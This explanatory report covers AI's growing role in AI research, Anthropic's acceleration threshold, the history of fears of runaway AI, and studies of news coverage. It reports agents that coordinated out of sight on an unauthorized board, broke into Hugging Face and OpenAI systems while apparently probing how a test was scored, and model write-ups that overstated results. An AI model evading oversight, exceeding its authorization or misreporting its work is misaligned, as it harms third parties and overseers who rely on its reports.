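Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This estimate agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and an individual's productivity gain does not fully carry over to the company.

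### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss, which is the average penalty on a base model's next-token predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI reported its models' loss over time on text from its own code that the models had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from the published data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

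Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more of both than the last. Something other than the usual scaling therefore seems to have improved. The record alone does not show whether AI or people found the improvements. A sevenfold change in this rate also does not mean that research became seven times as fast, because the same fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in useful ability. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which is a forecast rather than a measurement of AI's contribution.

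### How well AI does research on its own

METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Direct tests of research skill also give mixed results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose experiments, one of the skills in which people were expected to keep an advantage over AI the longest. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the outcome. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, needing about 43% as much for the same result. The best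 models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This matters for the bottleneck objection because, if computing power for experiments limits research, a system that learns more from each experiment eases that limit, while one that only writes code faster does not. An earlier internal test at Anthropic had a similar result. The Next Web reports that at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step compared well with the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. People are more likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the figures do not show that Claude has better judgement in general.

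Models have done much worse when they had to invent something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

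The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Someone who read only the write-ups would have thought the research was going better than it was, and an automated process that relied on them might have based its next step on an improvement that had not happened.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the study dates from July, before the newest models. Still, as in Epoch AI's test, the agents could do the technical work but did not produce research that experts would accept.

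These failures are compatible with METR's finding of a twofold speedup. A researcher who comes up with the idea and rejects the bad results can work much faster with an agent that runs the experiments, even if the agent would make no progress alone.

### Whether the gains are compounding

The measurements suggest that AI is shortening the cycle of improvement, but they do not yet show whether successive gains are getting larger or smaller. Better tools could double the pace once, like an increase in the constant *k* in the growth equation, and progress could still fade later if *r* were below 1.

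To tell the difference, researchers would need to know whether the pace is still rising. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year on its index and gained 20 in the year to October 2026. Gains of 10 points in each half of that year would mean one jump to a new speed, while gains of 7 and then 13 would mean progress was still accelerating. METR's 95% interval for the whole year corresponds to a gain of 15 to 28 points, so researchers can hardly distinguish the two cases from public data.

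Cotra's third step complicates the comparison, because ideas become harder to find and AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. A steady pace would therefore mean that AI's contribution was rising about as fast as the problems were getting harder.

Some commentators expect much more. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra reaches a similar date for superintelligence if the acceleration compounds. Both recognise that this may not happen. METR offers them some support, as it saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in that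 conclusion. Earlier forecasts had also been too low. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

A second year of measurements would help more than extrapolating further from the first. The case for compounding would be much stronger if AI's help made progress three times as fast as the old rate in the year to October 2027, without faster growth in computing power. If progress slowed towards the old rate, that would suggest that the easy gains from AI assistance had run out.

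### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to its models' capabilities, already included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the threshold is reached if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

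Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. That version's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

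METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

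Early in November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company explained that it was relying on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not on observations of its current ones.

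The policy allows this because it says "observe or expect". A company that waited for a clear observation would spend months collecting data while its models were already improving at the faster rate, and the result might still be unclear, as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 shows. Cotra read the same evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. The two positions differ on whether the doubling has happened yet, but either one meets the policy's condition.

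The announcement is thus a forecast with consequences for the company's own rules, and outsiders cannot check it without the data behind it. It is not a claim that recursive self-improvement, in Anthropic's sense, has begun, because progress can double while people still choose the research and judge the results.

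## How runaway intelligence became a public fear

By the time Anthropic said it had met its threshold, the public had been hearing for almost 60 years about the idea of AI that improves itself until humans can't control it. The idea came mainly from films and futurists at first, and later from people who build AI.

### Films and futurists

In 1965 people saw I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as little more than an intellectual game, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Good was serious and, at the time, hopeful. His paper opens with a sentence that later writers usually leave out: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat explains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good thought people needed such machines to solve problems like the nuclear arms race.

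Good then advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The film showed a mass audience a soft-spoken, capable computer, HAL 9000, that kills most of a spaceship's crew after learning that two of them plan to disconnect it. HAL does not improve itself, so the film contains no intelligence explosion, although Arthur C. Clarke's accompanying novel credits "Minsky and Good" with a way to grow artificial brains automatically.

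In a short biography for an award in 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge first wrote about the "Singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, borrowing a word that John von Neumann had used in a similar sense in the 1950s. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The symposium can't have had a large audience, but Vinge let anyone copy and translate the full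 text. Burden credits the essay with popularising the term.

The first two *Terminator* films came out between Vinge's two pieces and reached far more people. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer system called Skynet learns "at a geometric rate", becomes self-aware within a month and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. The film took about $205 million in North American cinemas, which is nearly 50 million tickets at the average price of the time, about $4.20. It covers the runaway learning in one line of dialogue and is mostly about killer robots.

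The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented the same idea as something to look forward to. In his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he dated the Singularity to 2045 and expected people to merge with their machines. TIME put his prediction on its cover in February 2011 with the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Whether people find rapid self-improvement frightening therefore depends on what they expect the resulting AI to do. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", as Burden recounts, and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture.

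Eliezer Yudkowsky also began as an enthusiast. His institute at first aimed to build safe advanced AI itself, and only later stopped trying to speed up its arrival. He already thought that the first AI able to modify itself might quickly gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world", so the outcome would depend on whether its designers had made it friendly. His blog reached far fewer people than a Hollywood film, but some of its readers went on to run AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI".

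In 2014 famous people took up the warning. That summer, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* developed the argument into an academic book. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in October he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" and that it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". His remarks brought Good's argument to a worldwide news audience. But neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher, and no AI system of the time could hold a sensible conversation, so it was easy to regard the danger as remote.

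### Open letters, a scenario and a bestseller

ChatGPT made the danger seem closer. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the more powerful GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training anything stronger for at least six months. The letter warned of propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk and Stuart Russell, but no leading company paused.

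At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word statement that called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction, so people could sign it whether they feared runaway self-improvement, engineered viruses or something else. TIME's 12 June issue had "The End of Humanity" on the cover.

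In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario about an imaginary company called OpenBrain. The company uses each generation of AI agents to speed up research on the next and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, people slow down and keep control. Several of the five thought events would probably take longer than the title suggests. The scenario reached millions of people through online videos, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

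In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares followed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller whose title states its conclusion. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue aims that nobody chose and would have no reason to keep people alive. Unlike *AI 2027*, the book offers no way out except not building the system.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

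In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the agents had been getting into other systems for two months without anyone noticing. They also reached a group of OpenAI's own computers and exposed some of the company's internal data.

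OpenAI called this the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It let three outside researchers investigate, but limited them to the week of the attack and a few days in its offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026), found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

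Amodei described the agents in the incident as a "fanatically devoted collective", while others blamed ordinary negligence by a company that had failed to contain or watch its own software. Both can be right, because poor containment explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement about pacing the development of the most advanced models. They warned that AI might greatly accelerate its own development or outgrow human oversight. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that Amodei, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen signed, and that the number of signatories reached 1,319 within three days. The statement attracted far less attention than a resignation six weeks later.

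### A resignation, an estimate and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His detailed position was more moderate. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what it would do as the pressure grew. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

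The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several, so the thread reached fewer than 169 million people. Still, few warnings about AI have reached so many people so quickly.

The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI could kill all humans. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate is a personal judgement about an event that has never happened, so nobody can check it by counting cases, as they can with a hallucination rate. It still matters because Hubinger knows the technical work well and had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer.

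The estimate changed slightly as it spread. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, but paddo's summary says "this decade", which most readers would take to end around 2030. Coxon had said people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", so the two statements were easy to confuse.

That weekend Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. The incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, he wrote, but in six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars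 in damage.

Amodei proposed that AI companies first let outside evaluators work permanently inside them, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then coordinate with one another, and finally governments worldwide would do the same. He did not ask for a halt, and he defended having been unenthusiastic about a pause in 2023, when he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He wrote that studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

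Amodei's essay defines recursive self-improvement more loosely than his company does. The company's definition requires full autonomy, but Amodei applied the term to AI's growing role in research and wrote that it "is starting to happen". Readers who knew only the company's definition could have concluded that AI was already doing this research without people.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but questioned whether the company winning it should set the pace.

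### How the explainers defined RSI

Within days, news organisations were explaining RSI to readers who had never heard of it. Their explanations varied, as four articles show. Many outlets ran the Associated Press story, including Fortune (*What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). Scribner (2026) wrote *What "RSI" means* for Axios. The Harvard Gazette interviewed Jonathan Zittrain, and the Japanese technology site @IT covered the subject for software professionals.

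| | How it defines RSI | Who speaks | Images | Does it separate AI assistance from full autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Two ways: any AI feedback, or full autonomy | Anthony Aguirre and the computer scientist John Thickstun | Hardly any | Yes |
| Axios | AI building better versions of itself "without human guidance" | Good, Anthropic, unnamed researchers and critics | A bomb made of circuitry | Yes, below a headline about doomsday |
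| Harvard Gazette | Anthropic's definition | Zittrain | A family tree, a dog | Only through the definition |
| @IT | A cycle of AI developing AI, in three stages | Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei | None | Yes, in most detail |

@IT gives the clearest explanation of recursive self-improvement (RSI), which it divides into three stages. In the first, AI writes code and analyses results while people set the goals and approve changes. In the second, AI runs whole cycles of experiments on a question that people have chosen. In the third, AI also decides what to work on next, and only this stage is RSI in the strong sense. The article applies these stages to a real case in which nine copies of Claude did alignment research for five days on a problem that people had set, using a method of evaluation that people had chosen. It explains that this was not full RSI because the AI had not redesigned a leading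 model's architecture, its learning objectives or the whole training system on its own. However, everyone the article quotes about the danger works or has worked at Anthropic.

The Associated Press story quoted opposing views. Aguirre called full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", while Thickstun said that a kind of RSI had been going on for years and that attempts to have AI train better AI had brought only minor improvements. Editors gave the story very different headlines. Mint asked whether models would become able to improve autonomously. Fortune put Aguirre's verdict in its headline without the "probably" and identified him there only as a physics professor. Readers had to open the article to learn that he also runs the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023.

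Axios also separates the two meanings and ends by saying that "RSI isn't here yet", but the bomb and a headline about doomsday come first. Zittrain uses gentler images. To explain how a superintelligence might outwit people, he says that his dog would like to stop him leaving the house but hasn't worked out how. He also distinguishes the worry from the *Terminator* films, in which machines set out to attack people. He says little about how much of the research AI does today, although his interviewer points out that people do not think current models can cause a human catastrophe.

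Not every explainer distinguished between the terms. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* defines RSI as AI that develops the next generation "without requiring significant human intervention", then says it is "already entering practical application". Its evidence is that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, which is assistance rather than RSI. It also illustrates the explosion with an AI that becomes 10% smarter and therefore 10% faster at making itself smarter. On the most natural reading, that is steady exponential growth (*r* = 1 in the growth equation), not an explosion.

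The Chinese site Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) ranked AI systems on five levels of autonomy and put most current ones at the second or third. It also asked whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) was the way to superintelligence or a business that sells panic. American critics shared the suspicion that it was a business.

### An insider, a story and an event

The biggest waves of public alarm, in 2023 and 2026, had three things in common. People had just seen something new, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the first case and the break-in at Hugging Face in the second. An insider, Hinton in 2023 and Coxon in 2026, left a leading company and gave a warning. And the danger could be stated in a sentence that anyone could repeat, whether about extinction or about AI that builds a better AI.

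An insider's warning, a real incident and an explanation of RSI each seem to do less without the others. Jan Leike, a head of alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to products. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which puts Leike's at about six million. No incident like the one at Hugging Face had preceded Leike's complaint. *AI 2027* had a former insider and a gripping story, but no such incident either. The explanation of RSI was also available before the alarm. Business Standard reported Anthropic's June figures on AI-written code in an article about whether RSI was the path to human-level AI, and the headline didn't mention doomsday.

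A few episodes chosen with hindsight cannot prove that this combination causes alarm. AI was also far more capable and more widely used in 2026 than in 2024, which would have made any warning more credible.

The break-in was a failure of alignment and containment, but the fear that spread afterwards was largely about runaway improvement. ChatGPT was not improving itself, and the agents at Hugging Face were not building their successors. Amodei's essay gives the best reason for connecting the two, which is that agents with the same flaws and much greater ability could do far more harm. That is a reasonable argument about the future, but the incident is not evidence of how quickly agents will become that capable.

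### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

While reporters were trying to explain what superintelligence might be, the US government gave the word a different meaning. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". He also asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 responded, and 65% preferred "super intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*.

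On 29 September, hours after a White House lunch with technology executives about the risks of AI, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not laws or documents already issued. The stated reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the aim as improving the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

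The order applies the name "Super Intelligence" to everything that US law already calls artificial intelligence. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The order therefore covers a program that recommends films, although no existing system meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

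"Super Intelligence" was an odd term to choose for reassurance, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spent years connecting it with human extinction. The government also uses the term inconsistently. On the home page of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says America is in a race "for" Super Intelligence, which suggests the country does not yet have it, although by the order's definition it has existed there for decades. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, half of which went to projects with "AI" in their names.

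Others refused to follow. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near superintelligence. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

The difference between the two meanings could matter for law. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A ban using the researchers' meaning would forbid a kind of system that nobody has yet built, while one using the order's meaning would forbid every chatbot and spam filter in the country.

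## How news coverage describes AI and its risks

During the wave of alarm in September 2026, critics from opposite political sides accused the news media of frightening people about AI. Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) complained that the broadcast networks were offering "Forecasts, not facts". Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism at the 'End of the World'*, said the corporate press would rather chase clicks than challenge the rich. Both gave striking examples, but examples cannot show how common such stories are. Researchers measure that through content analysis, collecting a sample of stories, sorting them by fixed rules and counting the results.

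### How a content analysis works

For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles. Some mentioned AI only in passing, and others were about the airline Air India. The researchers had a language model name three central topics of each article and kept the 8,924 articles in which AI was one of them.

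The second step is coding, in which people or programs assign each story to categories the researchers have defined. The choice of categories can determine what a study finds. For example, *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* quotes a Wall Street Journal phone notification that "ChatGPT admitted to fueling a man's delusions". A coder recording whether stories present AI as a benefit or a cost would mark this as a cost. A coder recording human-like language would mark it as giving ChatGPT a mind, because admitting something requires knowing that one did it. Both would be right, so the same notification could support a claim that coverage is too hostile to AI or that it credits AI with too much.

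Coders can also disagree about a single category. One might take "admitted" as a claim about a mind, and another as a loose way to say that ChatGPT produced some text. So researchers have several people code the same stories separately and check how often they agree. A simple percentage can mislead when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 headlines and each marks 10 as implying a mind, but only 6 are the same. They agree on 92 headlines, which sounds excellent, but if each had picked 10 at random they would still have agreed on about 82. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

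alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Here it is 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

### Before ChatGPT

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In a 2018 study of the British media, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Canadian researchers found that their country's media treated AI mainly as business news and quoted few critics.

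*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines news coverage of AI in the last year before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, on 40 variables. Agreement between the coders, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.8. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%.

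That lead depends heavily on one newspaper. The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and 58% of its articles stressed benefits, compared with 38% at the New York Times and 29% at the Washington Post. If the three papers were weighted equally, benefits would lead by only about 42% to 40%.

In early 2022, these newspapers gave regular readers more reason to think AI was overrated than to fear it. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, such as systems that did less than their makers had promised. Only 9% raised unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", five articles mentioned mass job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used it tended to criticise it as hype.

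### After ChatGPT

Coverage of AI in the three papers peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023 after ChatGPT's release. The evidence on tone is less clear. Vicsek and colleagues cite some studies that found more emphasis on risks than before and one that found coverage was still mostly positive. They also note that most analyses of this period covered only headlines or parts of articles.

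In their sample from January 2022 to September 2024, Piper and Pearman estimated that an article about AI in a North American outlet had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. Articles from the same North American outlets that were not mainly about AI had a 41% chance, which suggests that journalists had not singled AI out for bad publicity. However, these other articles came from the same search for "AI", so they are not a random sample of the news.

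The researchers also had two language models extract the moral of each story. The morals of North American stories more often involved risk, greed or exploitation than those elsewhere, and less often involved progress or cooperation. They were 15 percentage points more likely to be cautionary, but the gap fell to 5 points once the researchers controlled for the stories' negative tone. The 5-point figure may understate how much the gap concerns AI itself, because warning about AI is likely to make a story negative.

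Coverage can also be neither promotional nor hostile. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and they tended to present its arrival as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of the big technology companies and left too little room for people who wanted to resist AI altogether. His point applies to both alarming and enthusiastic stories, since either can leave readers thinking that nobody can refuse the technology.

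### Which risks the stories were about

The largest study of risk coverage is Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that reported at least one harm or risk. An article could fall into several categories:

| Risk | Share of articles reporting a harm |
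|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the AI articles collected. This is strong evidence that the press did not focus mainly on doom in those years.

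The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the harms and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97, but GPT-4o coded the rest. Compared with the researchers' own coding across all categories, GPT-4o scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases. Errors of this size could easily reverse the order of content safety and existential risk, but they could not plausibly make existential risk as common as societal risk. The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls.

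Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles versus 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). By region, existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and least common in Africa.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looked more closely at 12,385 articles from six countries. It used the same news database and covered the same period, so the two studies are not independent. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of South African articles but only 25% of Israeli ones. Misinformation, the category closest to hallucination, appeared in 15% to 22% of articles, depending on the country. That category also included false content that people deliberately make with AI, and many of the stories about such content were about elections.

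In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets could report the same category of AI risk but mean different things by it. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36% of their articles compared with 25% for left-leaning outlets. Their examples included chatbots biased against conservatives and Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage programs that discriminate against people of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. On the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets emphasized weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets emphasized mass harm or extinction. Two people who tell a pollster they worry about "AI safety" could therefore have read about quite different dangers.

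### Human-like language and pictures

Critics often complain that journalists write about chatbots as if they were people. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, measured how often this happens. They selected 1,631 articles that centred on language models from a set of 18,032 articles about AI, published by 15 outlets from 2022 to 2024. They then hand-coded 2,188 sentences in which a language model was the grammatical subject.

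Nguyen and Wischnewski found that 45.5% of the articles centred on language models presented the technology as an agent, something that acts. Only 8.8% (0.8% of all 18,032 articles) described it as having thoughts or other mental abilities, and none described it as having feelings. Agreement between the coders was just short of the usual standard, with alphas of 0.76 and 0.78. The New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used mental language more than other outlets, but its use did not differ between regions.

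The 45.5% figure does not measure error. "ChatGPT wrote the essay" treats the program as an agent, but it is an ordinary way to describe what happened, like "the storm destroyed the house". Some journalists also used mental language to attack chatbots, calling them "bullshitters". Explicit corrections were rare, with only about 6% of the sentences denying that the model could do or think something.

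The distinction has become harder to draw since 2024, because companies now sell systems called agents that do carry out long series of actions. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick. And it’s all about the money* (2026) argues that words used to describe the break-in at Hugging Face, such as "agents", "messages" and "message board", exaggerate what pieces of code can do and hide the real problem, which it sees as the economics of the industry and who owns AI. This objection is too broad, because the programs did exchange text through a shared board and change what they did as a result, which is hard to report without words like these. The objection is stronger against Dario Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted collective", which attributes an emotional attitude to the programs and not just a pattern of behaviour.

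These counts don't include pictures. Nielsen notes that some articles about killer robots come with a still from a *Terminator* film. Even Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which calls extinction a fantasy, appeared under a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*.

### Who supplies the frames

Journalists depend on other people to explain AI, and the choice of people goes with the tone of the story. Vicsek and colleagues recorded who was quoted in each of their 208 articles. Most articles quoted more than one kind of source, so the first five rows overlap:

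| Who the article quotes | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Researchers and engineers outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Politicians and officials | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Activists | 8 | 88% | 13% |
| Only people with a stake in the AI product discussed | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Nobody with a stake in it | 41 | 71% | 12% |

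Three-quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company, and 4% quoted an activist. University researchers were not always neutral, because many were describing systems they were building.

The subject of a story may explain both its sources and its tone, so the table does not prove that sources determine the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one covering a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. Editors also affect the tone. When the New York Times quoted only people with a stake in the product, it still stressed costs in 38% of cases, because the journalists added their own criticism. The Wall Street Journal stressed costs in 7% of such cases.

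Later critics describe a similar dependence on companies in news coverage. Tech Policy Press' *interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* finds that the New York Times centres its AI coverage on technology companies and their continuing storylines, and defines AI loosely. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute says reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, says coverage lacks follow-up stories on whether a product worked, because by then reporters have moved on to the next one.

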